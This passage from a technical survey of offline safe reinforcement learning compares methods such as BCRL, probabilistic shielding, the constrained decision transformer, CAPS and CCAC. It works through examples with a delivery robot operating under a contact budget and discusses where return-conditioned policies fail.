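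The paper then checks the hazard critic against actual outcomes, which would be useful for every method of this kind. On three tasks with violations, the critic had classified the executed action as feasible in 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation in the same episode. Later actions were partly responsible for some of these violations. The critic also rejected between 9% and 32% of safe steps. The paper concludes that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states. FOCAL stays within the benchmark's budgets partly because those budgets allow for such mistakes.

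One response is to make the estimates more pessimistic. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) introduces FASP, which uses reachability analysis to label logged data as safe or unsafe over the long run and trains an autoencoder and a safety classifier on the labels. It also estimates reward and cost pessimistically for actions outside the log. Pessimism is reasonable because V_h is close to a minimum over estimates, so it favours actions whose hazard the critic has underestimated. FOCAL guards against this more mildly by training two hazard critics and using the higher estimate. Both corrections shrink the estimated feasible region, and neither can distinguish dangerous states from states that are merely rare in the log.

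### Bringing the budget back

A rule that allows no violations is too strict for many tasks. The delivery robot's manager, for example, permits ten contacts. BCRL, the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, makes the feasible region depend on how much budget is left.

Let V_C(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve from state s, and let Q_C(s, a) be the lowest after taking action a in that state. A policy with remaining budget b may take an action only if Q_C(s, a) ≤ b. After 9 contacts the robot has a remaining budget of 1, so BCRL rules out an action that leads to 8 more, although CPQ's filter would allow it.

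In a deterministic environment, it is enough to track the remaining budget. After a step with cost c, a budget of b becomes (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. The paper proves that a policy that takes only permitted actions then keeps every run within its discounted budget, provided the critic is exact.

Chance breaks this. Suppose b is 5 and the robot is about to enter a lobby that is equally likely to be empty, with a lowest future cost of 0, or crowded, with a lowest future cost of 8. Ignoring discounting, Q_C is 4, so the robot may enter. Entering costs nothing, and the budget stays at 5. If the lobby turns out to be crowded, no action fits the budget any more. BCRL's *soft* update is instead

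b′ = V_C(s′) + (b − Q_C(s, a))/γ

In the empty lobby the new budget is 0 + 1 = 1, and in the crowded one it is 8 + 1 = 9. The robot always has a permitted action, and the new budgets average 5. In general, the immediate cost plus the discounted average of the new budgets equals the old budget, and the proof uses this to show that the expected total cost cannot exceed κ.

This moves budget from lucky runs to unlucky ones, as insurance does. It also brings back the problem of the two runs at the ramp. If the lobby were crowded only once in a hundred visits, but the lowest possible cost on that visit were 400, Q_C would again be 4. The robot could enter, and its budget would jump to 401 if the lobby were crowded, though the constraint would still hold on average.

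To learn this from a log, BCRL first trains cost critics with implicit Q-learning, ignoring reward. It then gives each log entry a random budget between Q_C(s, a) and the largest possible value, computes the next budget, and trains a reward-maximising policy that takes the budget as an extra input. Every entry can be used, because every action fits within some budget, and one trained policy can serve any κ. However, nothing at run time blocks an action that exceeds the budget. The policy should imitate the actions it was trained on, which all fit within their budgets, but the theorem covers only policies that never exceed the budget.

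In a small grid world where the exact answer can be computed, BCRL kept to the limit and lost a little reward when movements were noisy. On all 38 DSRL tasks its average cost was within budget, and on 16 it had the best reward of the safe methods compared. The scores are averages over three budgets, so they aren't directly comparable with FISOR's. The results behind them also vary widely. On one task where a robot must press buttons, the normalised cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Because costs can't be negative, at least one result in that average must have been more than five times the budget.

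The paper also used about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait. One simulated ship followed the learned policy while the surrounding ships replayed their recorded paths, and each approach to within 555 metres of another vessel incurred a cost:

| | Close-quarters rate | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
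| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

CAPS, LSPC and CCAC are other recent methods that adapt to different budgets. CCAC's ship travelled at 21 metres per second, nearly five times the captains' speed, and never reached its destination. BCRL produced the most usable learned policy, but its improvement on the captains is small, with a standard deviation of 3 points over three training runs. The replayed ships also could not react to BCRL's ship, as real ones would.

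### A shield built from counts

BCRL's theorem assumes exact critics, and the FOCAL measurements show how far a learned critic can be from exact. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) judges safety without a critic. The method counts transitions in the log and computes how far the true transition probabilities could be from the observed frequencies. A *shield* then removes every action that isn't safe enough under the worst probabilities in that range.

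This method requires more knowledge than the others. The states and actions must be few enough to list. Someone must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are. The method also starts from a baseline policy, which it can estimate from the log.

For an action that occurs N times in a state, Hoeffding's inequality gives each transition probability a margin of

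η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

where δ_T is the total permitted chance of error, δ, divided by the number of possible transitions. With δ = 0.1 and 800 transitions, the margin is 0.70 for 10 observations, 0.22 for 100 and 0.16 for 200.

The program then calculates, for every state and action, the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It assumes the worst transition probabilities within the margins and the safest choices afterwards. The shield allows an action if this probability is above 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.2 and an action led to an unsafe state 2% of the time and otherwise straight to a target. After 100 observations, the worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state is 24%, and the shield blocks the action. After 200, it is 18%, and the shield allows it. CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the log, so it would be the same in both cases.

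The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows leaves the robot able to reach a target safely with probability at least 1 − θ. It does not guarantee that the learned policy will do so. Galesloot and colleagues leave out risks already taken, to keep the computation manageable. Suppose a shortcut has a 15% chance of harm each time and otherwise leaves the robot where a perfectly safe route exists. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the shortcut every time, but a policy that takes it ten times has about an 80% chance of coming to harm.

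The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one acceptable action. In a state with none, the program allows the action with the best worst-case probability and any others close to it, and the guarantee does not hold. This must happen often with small logs. In one experiment, a maze with two roaming ghosts and about 118,000 states, θ was 0.01. An action that could lead straight into a ghost would, by the formula, need roughly 80,000 observations before the shield could certify it.

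Policy improvement then uses only the actions that the shield allows. The team mainly used SPIBB, a method for *safe policy improvement*, where "safe" refers to reward, as it does in the CQL paper's guarantee. SPIBB copies the baseline for any action that is rare in the log and optimises the rest. The shielded version first removes blocked actions from the baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the others. If a baseline chose three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the third was blocked, the new probabilities would be 60%, 40% and 0%. Without this step, SPIBB would copy the baseline's dangerous actions where data is scarce.

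Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four problems: randomly generated ones, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and the maze. With small logs, the shielded methods generally earned more reward than the unshielded ones, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the maze, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, at every log size. With large logs, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally.

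On the frozen lake, small logs produced shielded policies that avoided the holes but also never reached the goal. The experiments infer safety from reward, since only unsafe states give a negative reward. A negative average therefore proves that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may do so too. With θ fixed, the narrower margins that come with a larger log let more risky actions through the shield, and on some problems the shielded baseline got worse as the log grew.

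## The Constrained Decision Transformer

If the building's manager cut the limit from 10 contacts per run to 5 for a week because a school was visiting, a robot trained with CPQ, COptiDICE or DRCORL would need retraining, because all three use the limit κ during training. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), like BCRL, takes the limit as an input, so the manager can change the limit before any run. Unlike BCRL, CDT has no critics and learns only by imitation. Liu and colleagues built it by adding costs to the decision transformer, a method for tasks with only a reward.

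### Asking a sequence model for a return

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of items called tokens and predicts what comes next. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained one on logged episodes, with three tokens for each step: the state, the action and the *return-to-go*, which is the reward still to come in that episode. If an episode's total reward is 80 and 30 of it has come so far, the return-to-go is 50. The program can calculate this because the logged episode is already over.

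The network learns to predict each logged action from the most recent tokens. At run time the future reward is unknown, so the user supplies a target, say 80, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. The network then outputs the kind of action that drivers took when they had that much reward still to come. Training doesn't use a Bellman equation or search for the highest estimate, so errors like the false 8 at the doorway don't arise.

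The result can be much better than typical logged behaviour. In one demonstration, a network trained only on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target. On nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. It was competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games but scored far lower on the fourth (15 against 104).

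Chen and colleagues also cloned only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of each log. With plenty of data, the best of these clones did about as well as the decision transformer, which suggests that the return-to-go is largely an adjustable filter on what to imitate. But finding the best percentage requires trial runs in the environment.

### A fourth token and a random policy

CDT adds a fourth token to each step, the *cost-to-go*, which is the cost still to come in the episode. The deployment loop is short:

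1. Set the targets, for example a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and observe the first state.
2. Feed the last ten steps to the network, draw an action from its output and carry it out.
3. Subtract the observed reward from the first target and the observed cost from the second.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the run ends.

If the initial targets are a reward of 80 and 10 contacts, and the robot has earned 30 and made 4 contacts after 40 steps, the remaining targets are 50 and 6. The network then imitates logged drivers who went on to earn a further reward of 50 and make 6 more contacts.

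The loop needs to measure reward and cost at every step, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A bumper can count contacts as they happen, but a hospital may not learn for weeks whether a treatment did harm. The loop also cannot block an action. After 12 contacts the cost target is −2, a value that never appeared in training because costs are never negative, so the network's behaviour is least predictable once the robot has gone over the limit.

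The original decision transformer outputs a single action. CDT outputs a bell curve over actions, with a mean and a standard deviation, and draws the action from it. For each logged action a, training minimises

−log π(a | tokens) − η × H(π)

The first term is small when the network gives the logged action a high probability. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the curve is, and η sets its weight. For a single steering angle whose predicted mean is typically off by e, the best standard deviation is e/√(1 − η). With an error of 2 degrees and η = 0.1, the entropy term widens the standard deviation only slightly, from 2 degrees to 2.1.

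Liu and colleagues conjecture that randomness makes the policy safer when it makes an error about an unfamiliar action. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The third is missing from the log and has a cost of 10, while the other two have no cost. A deterministic policy that wrongly chooses the third action incurs a cost of 10 every time. A policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to reward takes it half the time, for an average cost of 5. The example has limited relevance to CDT, which never ranks actions by estimated reward, and an average cost of 5 is still poor when 0 was available. The experiments show that randomness in the policy helps, but the reason remains unclear.

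### Requests that no logged run met

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive what a perfectly trained CDT would do with unlimited data. If F is the requested pair of reward and cost, then

π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

π_β is the behaviour policy, and P(F | s, a) is the proportion of logged runs that went on to achieve exactly F after taking action a in state s. P(F | s) is the same proportion for all actions together. Suppose that at a junction the logged drivers chose the corridor 60% of the time and the lobby 40%, and that 1% of the corridor runs and 6% of the lobby runs went on to earn 80 with 10 contacts. The overall proportion is 3%, so CDT takes the lobby with probability 0.4 × 0.06/0.03, or 80%.

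Now suppose the best logged run with at most 10 contacts earned 60 with 7 contacts, and every run that earned 90 made at least 25 contacts. If the manager asks for a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, both proportions are zero and the formula is undefined. The network still outputs an action, which may imitate the runs that earned 90, the runs with about 10 contacts, or something in between. Such requests are easy to make because the natural way to get a good policy from a decision transformer is to ask for a high reward, and asking for too much does little harm when there are no costs.

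CDT resolves the conflict by adding artificial examples to the log before training. The program draws a cost at random from the range in the log, and then a reward above the best that any logged run earned at exactly that cost. It finds the highest-reward run that kept within the cost, copies its states and actions, and shifts its targets to match the request. For the request (90, 10) it uses the run that earned 60 with 7 contacts and adds 30 to every reward token and 3 to every cost token:

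| Point in the run | Original reward and cost to go | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60, 7 | 90, 10 |
| Halfway | 35, 4 | 65, 7 |
| End | 0, 0 | 30, 3 |

The constant shift matches what happens at run time. A robot that starts with targets of 90 and 10, earns 25 and makes 3 contacts will have 65 and 7 left, as in the halfway row. The network therefore learns to respond to an impossible request by imitating the best safe run. This gives cost priority over reward without a multiplier or a cost critic. However, for such requests, CDT is trained only to match the best safe run in the dataset.

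Bai and colleagues also bound how far the average result can fall short of the request. The bound is proportional to

p × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps, p is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and α is the proportion of logged runs from the same start that achieved exactly the requested pair. With 200 steps, p = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the expression comes to 4,080, which is useless for a budget of 10. The bound does not apply to the request (90, 10) at all, because α is zero. As printed, the inequality for cost also limits only how far the actual cost can fall *below* the request, whereas safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above. The same argument applied to the negative of cost should provide one.

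### The Pareto frontier and ε-reducibility

How sharply reward and cost conflict depends on the log. Liu and colleagues describe this with two functions:

PF(κ) = the highest reward among logged episodes with cost at most κ

IPF(κ) = the highest reward among logged episodes with cost at least κ

PF is the *Pareto frontier*, and IPF is the inverse Pareto frontier. A log is *ε-reducible* at κ if PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε. The highest reward in the robot's log is 90, with PF(10) = 60 and IPF(10) = 90, so ε is −30. If the best run with 10 or more contacts had earned 55, ε would be 5. A method that ignored contacts and imitated the highest rewards would then tend to stay within the limit, so the problem would reduce to ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, for a given task, a smaller ε makes the best policy harder to find.

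They tested this on two tasks by deleting episodes with both a high reward and a cost above the limit. As a fraction of the highest reward, ε rose from −0.04 to 0.19 on one task and from −0.28 to 0.10 on the other. They then trained three methods that ignore cost. The average normalised cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for the decision transformer, from 4.20 to 0.85 for BCQ and from 1.08 to 0.28 for BEAR. The results fit the conjecture, but they are weak evidence that ε itself measures difficulty, because deleting unsafe episodes would probably make any method that stays close to its training data safer.

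Liu and colleagues state that values of ε are comparable only within one task, and that the concept may fail on noisy logs or where chance has a large effect. PF is the reward of a single episode, so one lucky run can change it. If a reckless driver happened to meet almost nobody and earned 90 with 2 contacts, PF(10) would rise to 90, ε would become 0, and the log would look much easier than it is.

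A lucky run would also corrupt the relabelling, since the network would learn to imitate the reckless driver whenever a request was impossible. CDT can guard against this by picking a run at random from those near the frontier, instead of always using the top one, or by deleting runs whose combination of reward and cost is rare in the log. To test these defences, the team falsified between 0.1% and 2% of the runs in a drone task's log so that dangerous ones appeared safe. With random picking, the normalised cost stayed between 0.31 and 0.86. With deletion, it stayed below 1 until 2% of the runs were false, when it reached 1.32. Deletion also removed some genuine runs.

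### Five tasks with a budget of 10

The original experiment simulated a car, a drone and a four-legged robot called Ant. In the Run tasks, they earn reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incur a cost for crossing them or breaking a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for following a large circle but must stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. The cost budget was 10, and each result is an average over 20 episodes from each of three training runs. CDT used the same settings on all five tasks.

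| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 | 0 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.48 | 0.74 | 4 |
| CDT with a deterministic policy | 86.02 | 4.55 | 1 |
| Decision transformer with a cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 0 |
| BC-Safe | 71.04 | 0.39 | 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.47 | 2.67 | 0 |
| CPQ | 75.92 | 2.84 | 3 |

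A decision transformer with an added cost token still exceeded the cost limit on every task. Its worst result came from the car's Run task, which Liu and colleagues describe as easy. Given targets for both reward and cost, it had a normalised cost of 11.83 there and earned more reward than any logged run. A plain clone of the whole log, which was given no targets, had a cost of only 0.01 on the same task. Bai and colleagues explain that the training treats both reward and cost as numbers to match, although only cost is a limit.

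Removing either relabelling or the stochastic policy pushed the average cost over the limit. Without relabelling, the cost was between 1.35 and 1.89 times the limit on all five tasks. The deterministic version averaged 4.55 times the limit, mostly because of the car's Run task, where its cost was 17.53 times the limit. It averaged 1.30 times the limit on the other four tasks. In a further test, the team held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target. With relabelling, the reward levelled off and the cost stayed within the limit, but without it the cost rose past the limit.

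BC-Safe also stayed within budget on every task. About half of CDT's lead over it comes from the drone's Run task, where CDT earned 63.6 and BC-Safe 32.7. BC-Safe used only 39% of its budget on average, so the team also tried cloning just the runs whose cost was near the limit. Those clones' costs ranged from 0 to 3.57 times the budget. A clone's cost can evidently differ greatly from that of the runs it imitates, which makes CDT's average cost of 0.72 more impressive.

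The logs suited CDT, however. To collect them, Liu and colleagues trained an online algorithm while gradually raising its cost limit to 80, then removed some of the runs whose combinations of reward and cost were common. The remaining runs covered many cost levels, so most cost targets had examples with similar costs. Few logs from a real building would cover the range of costs so evenly.

### Changing the budget after training

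To test whether CDT could adapt to different cost targets without retraining, the team varied the cost target and held the reward target fixed. They compared CDT with a clone that receives the cost limit as an extra input. The clone adapted to some extent within the range of costs in the log. Beyond that range, its cost rose steeply on the car's Run task, and its reward fell on the other tasks. CDT's actual cost followed the target but stayed below it, and levelled off once the target exceeded the highest cost in the log.

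Liu and colleagues call CDT the first successful method of this kind. But *SaFormer* (2023), posted a month earlier, also gave a sequence model a cost limit as input, and it met 11 of 12 limits on logs of a simulated runner. Those limits were moderate, since a tenth of the logged runs had met even the tightest. *SaFormer* failed only at the tightest limit on the smallest log, which held 202 runs.

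*GAS* (2026) later found that, on more complex tasks, CDT broke tight budgets and became too cautious as the budget grew. Bai and colleagues respond with RCDT, which keeps CDT's tokens but gives more weight to logged runs with high reward and low cost. It also trains a reward critic and a cost critic, whose estimates push the policy towards more reward and less cost. The weight on cost rises when the estimated cost exceeds a reference level. They report a better balance of reward and cost across several budgets, but RCDT depends partly on value estimates, which CDT had avoided. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead feeds the cost limit to a diffusion model that plans ahead, and uses a separate signal to steer the plan towards reward.

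### CAPS: switching between two policies

Adapting to a new budget doesn't require a sequence model. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train two ordinary policies, one to maximise reward while ignoring cost and the other to minimise cost while ignoring reward. Their method, CAPS, switches between them as the run proceeds. At each step both policies propose an action, and the program applies two rules:

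- Keep an action only if the cost so far plus Q_c(s, a) is at most κ.
- Of the actions that remain, take the one with the higher estimated reward. If none remains, take the one with the lower Q_c.

Q_c(s, a) is the future cost if the robot takes action a and then follows the careful policy for the rest of the run. Suppose κ is 10 and the robot has made 6 contacts when it reaches the lobby. The reward policy's action is to go straight across, with a Q_c of 3, and the careful policy's action is to take the side passage, with a Q_c of 1. Since 6 + 3 = 9 is within the limit, the robot goes straight across. If it had already made 8 contacts, the total would be 11, which is over the limit, so it would take the side passage. CPQ's filter would give the same result in both cases, because it doesn't count cost already incurred.

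The test checks only whether the robot could still finish within budget by being careful from the next step on. The cost critic therefore never has to evaluate the mixture of policies that the robot actually follows, and κ is used only at run time. Chemingui and colleagues also tried using fitted Q evaluation to estimate the cost of following each policy to the end. The robot became overcautious and earned little reward, which they attributed to estimation errors. Another likely reason is that following the reckless policy to the end would exceed the budget, even when one more fast step would not.

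Their theorem assumes an exact cost critic and a careful policy that achieves the lowest possible cost. From any state, the expected future cost is then at most

max(lowest possible future cost, κ − cost so far) + (steps left) × v

where v is the largest difference that chance can make in one step to the lowest achievable future cost. In a deterministic environment v is zero, and the robot keeps to its budget whenever that is possible. With chance the bound weakens quickly. If v is only 0.1 and 100 steps remain, the robot may average 10 contacts over its limit.

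BCRL's example of a lobby that is equally likely to be crowded or empty shows how this happens. With a remaining budget of 5 and a Q_c of 4, CAPS may have the robot enter. If the lobby is crowded, the robot makes 8 contacts. If it is empty, the robot still has its full budget and may make 5 contacts later. The average could therefore be 6.5, which is over the budget. BCRL's soft update prevents this by cutting the budget to 1 in the empty lobby.

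The two policies share most of their network, which improved the results but weakens the link to the theorem. In a task where a car must reach a goal, sharing raised the cost of the careful policy, which the cost test relies on as a fallback, from about 10 to 15 in one version of CAPS and from near 0 to about 20 in the other.

Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 benchmark tasks, using either implicit Q-learning (IQL) or an actor-critic method that penalises departures from logged actions (SAC+BC). Averaged over three budgets, the IQL version was safe on 34 tasks and the other on 30, against 19 for CDT. The results for individual budgets show how much depends on the limit. The first number is the budget for the Bullet and driving tasks, and the second is for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks:

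| Budget | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 / 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 / 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 / 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

At each individual budget, the IQL version was safe on fewer than 34 tasks. When normalised costs are averaged over budgets, unused budget at a loose limit can hide a violation at a tight one. Some of the safe policies also earned almost no reward. On the four tasks where a robot must press buttons, the IQL version's reward was between −0.08 and 0.14. In a later comparison on seven tasks with a budget of 10, Chemingui and colleagues found CAPS safe on five and O3SRL safe on six, though O3SRL trains for one budget at a time.

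### Critics that take the budget as an input

The Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (CCAC) gives the remaining budget to the policy and both critics. In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) label each logged step with the cost still to come in its episode, the same number as CDT's cost token, and treat it as the driver's budget at that moment. An action followed by 12 more contacts then counts as acceptable for a budget of 15 but out-of-distribution for a budget of 8, however common it is in the log.

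This usage differs from the ordinary one, in which an out-of-distribution action is rare or absent. The labels also rely on hindsight. If a driver edges carefully past a person and crashes ten minutes later, the careful action gets the same label as the crash. The effect should average out over enough similar runs, but a small log may not contain enough of them.

First, a conditional variational autoencoder learns to generate states and actions typical of a given budget, and a classifier learns to recognise those that would exceed it. Then the cost critic learns from the log, while a multiplier keeps its average estimate for the examples flagged by the classifier above a threshold. The team suggests setting this threshold higher than any budget in the log. This step resembles CPQ's penalty, and its theorem has the same form as CPQ's, which also lacks a term for sampling error. Finally, the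 policy maximises estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within the budget, for every budget in the log. A small network supplies a separate Lagrange multiplier for each budget, so the penalty for a contact can be high when 2 contacts remain in the budget and low when 20 remain.

CCAC kept its average cost within budget on all nine tasks with a budget of 5 or 10. Its average reward was 0.91 and its average normalised cost was 0.39. CDT's were 0.90 and 1.84, and it stayed within budget on only three of the nine tasks. Rewards here are relative to the safe logged runs, so they aren't comparable with the scores in other papers. The logs were hard to learn from, since on eight of the nine tasks fewer than one logged run in ten had kept to the budget. Costs also varied a great deal between episodes. On the car's Circle task, CCAC's normalised cost averaged 0.73 with a standard deviation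 of 1.95, which is possible only if the cost of at least one episode was more than five times the budget.

Guo and colleagues also tested two situations absent from the training data. In the first, they doubled the budget halfway through a run, whereas the remaining budget in a logged run can only fall. CCAC adjusted, while the other adaptive methods went over budget or lost much of their reward. In the second, they deleted every logged run below a certain cost and set the budget at half that cost. CCAC earned a reward of 0.85 at a normalised cost of 0.25, and CDT earned 0.91 at 2.41. No complete run left in the log met this budget, so CCAC must have drawn on safe stretches of unsafe runs. CDT's relabelling cannot help here because it needs at least one complete safe run to copy.

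*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea of conditioning on the budget to implicit Q-learning. Guo and colleagues tested CCAC only on running and circling robots, and they expect its generator and classifier to work less well when states and actions have many more dimensions.

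## Where asking for an outcome fails

CDT imitates logged drivers who achieved the reward and cost that the manager now wants. This makes sense if their actions produced the result, but if they were lucky, the same actions can lead to a very different result next time. Imitation also helps little when the best result would require combining parts of several runs, because no driver achieved that result.

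### Requests that only lucky runs met

Suppose the delivery robot has two routes and the budget κ is 10 contacts. On route A, the robot always earns a reward of 5 and makes 5 contacts. On route B, it earns 10 but crosses a yard that is empty half the time and crowded the other half, so it makes either 0 contacts or 40. Route B's average cost is 20, twice the budget.

The manager asks for a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. Every logged run with that result took B. If the drivers chose each route half the time, the formula for a perfectly trained CDT gives the probability of taking B as 0.5 × 0.5/0.25 = 1. The policy therefore always takes B and makes 40 contacts in half its runs. More data does not help, because it would not change these proportions. CDT's relabelling does not help either, because the best safe run in this log was itself lucky.

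The other half of the B runs in the log made 40 contacts, which is evidence that B is dangerous. But those runs are labelled (10, 40), so CDT learns from them only what to do when someone asks for 40 contacts. A cost critic learns from every run that took B, so its estimate settles at the average of 20, and CPQ's filter would then block the route.

BC-Safe partly shares this problem. It keeps all the A runs and the lucky half of the B runs, so its clone takes B a third of the time and averages exactly 10 contacts. If the drivers had chosen B 80% of the time, the clone would take B two-thirds of the time and average 15 contacts.

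*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed the same failure for reward alone, in a task with three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among logged runs that earned 1, a third used the second action, so a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17. In the paper's test, a decision transformer averaged −0.02 at best, while CQL always earned 1.

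They also proved that a policy can reliably meet a request only if, at every point in a logged run, knowing that the run went on to meet the request doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. A request for (10, 0) fails this condition because the yard is empty in 50% of all B runs but in 100% of those that ended with (10, 0). A request for (5, 5) passes. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole run so far.

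### A guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a bound on how far a policy's average reward can fall short of the request. An episode has H steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of logged runs earn exactly the requested total.
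- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does when CDT runs.

With unlimited data, the shortfall is then at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is zero, the bound is also zero, and a policy conditioned on the best achievable reward obtains it. This holds even if the starting state is random.

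Even a little noise makes the bound large. With 1,000 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, it is 0.001 × 12 × 1,000,000 = 12,000. No run can earn more than 1,000, so the bound is uninformative. With full coverage (α = 1), it is still 3,000. To limit the shortfall to 100 with 10% coverage, ε would have to be about 0.000008, or one surprise in 120,000 steps. A robot that works among people will encounter surprises far more often. The bound that Bai and colleagues derived for reward and cost together has the same form.

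A policy can do well even when the bound on its loss is useless, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give one-step examples in which the loss is as large as the bound allows, up to a constant factor. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, while the second gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A policy asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action and averages 0.01. If asked for 0.99, it would choose the first.

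In another example, no request works well. Restated in terms of contacts, one route leads to a contact in 1% of runs and another in 99%, and the logged drivers took the dangerous route 99% of the time. Runs without contact therefore come equally often from both routes, since 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01. A policy asked for no contact takes the dangerous route half the time and makes contact in half its runs, although always taking the safe route would lead to contact in only 1%. This happens even though each route is within 1% of being deterministic.

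Performance can also be sensitive to small changes in the environment. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analysed a family of algorithms that includes the decision transformer as the case with a single round of training. For tasks with finitely many states, they proved that behaviour is near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. They also give an example of a random environment where performance appears to jump after an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities. In such an environment, a good result in a simulator with slightly wrong probabilities would be little reassurance.

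### Joining two logged runs

Chance plays no part in the other failure. Suppose the log holds just two runs, which both pass through the lobby:

| Part of the run | Reward | Contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: depot to lobby by the side corridor | 4 | 2 |
| Run 1: lobby to last door by the main hall | 5 | 20 |
| Run 2: depot to lobby through the canteen | 2 | 12 |
| Run 2: lobby to last door by the back corridor | 6 | 3 |

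Run 1 earned a reward of 9 with 22 contacts, and run 2 earned 8 with 15. Both exceeded the budget of 10 contacts, so BC-Safe would have no runs to clone. But the start of run 1 followed by the end of run 2 earns a reward of 10 with only 5 contacts.

Value learning finds this route by working backwards. In the lobby, the back corridor has a higher reward and a lower cost than the main hall, so the lobby's values are 6 for reward and 3 for cost. From the depot, the side corridor then has a total reward of 4 + 6 = 10 and a total cost of 2 + 3 = 5, while the canteen has a total reward of 8 and a total cost of 15. The Bellman equation uses only the lobby's values, regardless of which run they came from.

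A policy that conditions on outcomes has no such mechanism. No run from the depot ended with (10, 5), so the formula for CDT is undefined there and the network has to extrapolate. Suppose it takes the side corridor. The remaining request in the lobby is then (6, 3), the same label run 2 had at that point. A network given only the present state and the request would therefore take the back corridor and complete the best route. But CDT's input also includes the last few steps, and the only logged run that came through the side corridor went on to the main hall. No training example combines that history with a request for (6, 3), so the network might take either the main hall or the back corridor.

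Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this difference in an experiment with a point moving around a walled plane. Some logged runs went up from the test's starting position, and others went from the left side to the goal. The decision transformer failed completely because it reproduced whole runs from the starting position to the top. A simpler network that takes only the current state as input did almost as well as the value-learning methods. It too failed when the team added a third group of runs, which went right from the starting position. Its earlier success had come from copying the usual behaviour near the start, and the requested outcome had contributed little. One of the two value-learning methods also did poorly on this harder log.

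Good runs may also be possible but too rare to appear in a log of realistic size. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which one branch can give a reward of 1 per step and the other at most 0.5, but the logged behaviour seldom collects the larger reward. A total of 5 is about 98 times as likely on the worse branch, so asking for 5 leads the policy to choose that branch. Only asking for a total above half the number of steps favours the better branch, and with 20 steps it would take about ten billion logged runs to see such a total. Value learning needs examples of individual steps, which are plentiful.

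On most of the D4RL tasks tested, value learning beat return conditioning. The margin was widest in mazes that require stitching, which means combining parts of different logged runs. The decision transformer, which conditions on return, did better than value learning on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where the data was good but scarce. With 5,000 expert runs on the same task, value learning's performance recovered.

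Removing high-reward runs from the training data may also raise cost. Bai and colleagues deleted the 40% of runs with the highest reward from logs of five simulated robots with speed limits. CDT's normalised cost rose on four of the five, but it went over budget only on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where it rose from 0.04 to 1.64. RCDT, their version with critics, stayed within budget on all five.

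Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-Based Constraints*, also report that CDT often cannot stitch, and they relabel the logged runs using learned value functions. In the example, run 1's label at the depot could change from (9, 22) to (10, 5), because the learned values for the lobby would replace run 1's actual results from there on. A request for (10, 5) would then lead the robot into the side corridor. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead adds reward and cost critics to the transformer's training objective. Like RCDT, both methods depend partly on value estimates.

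### Conditioning on what the robot controls

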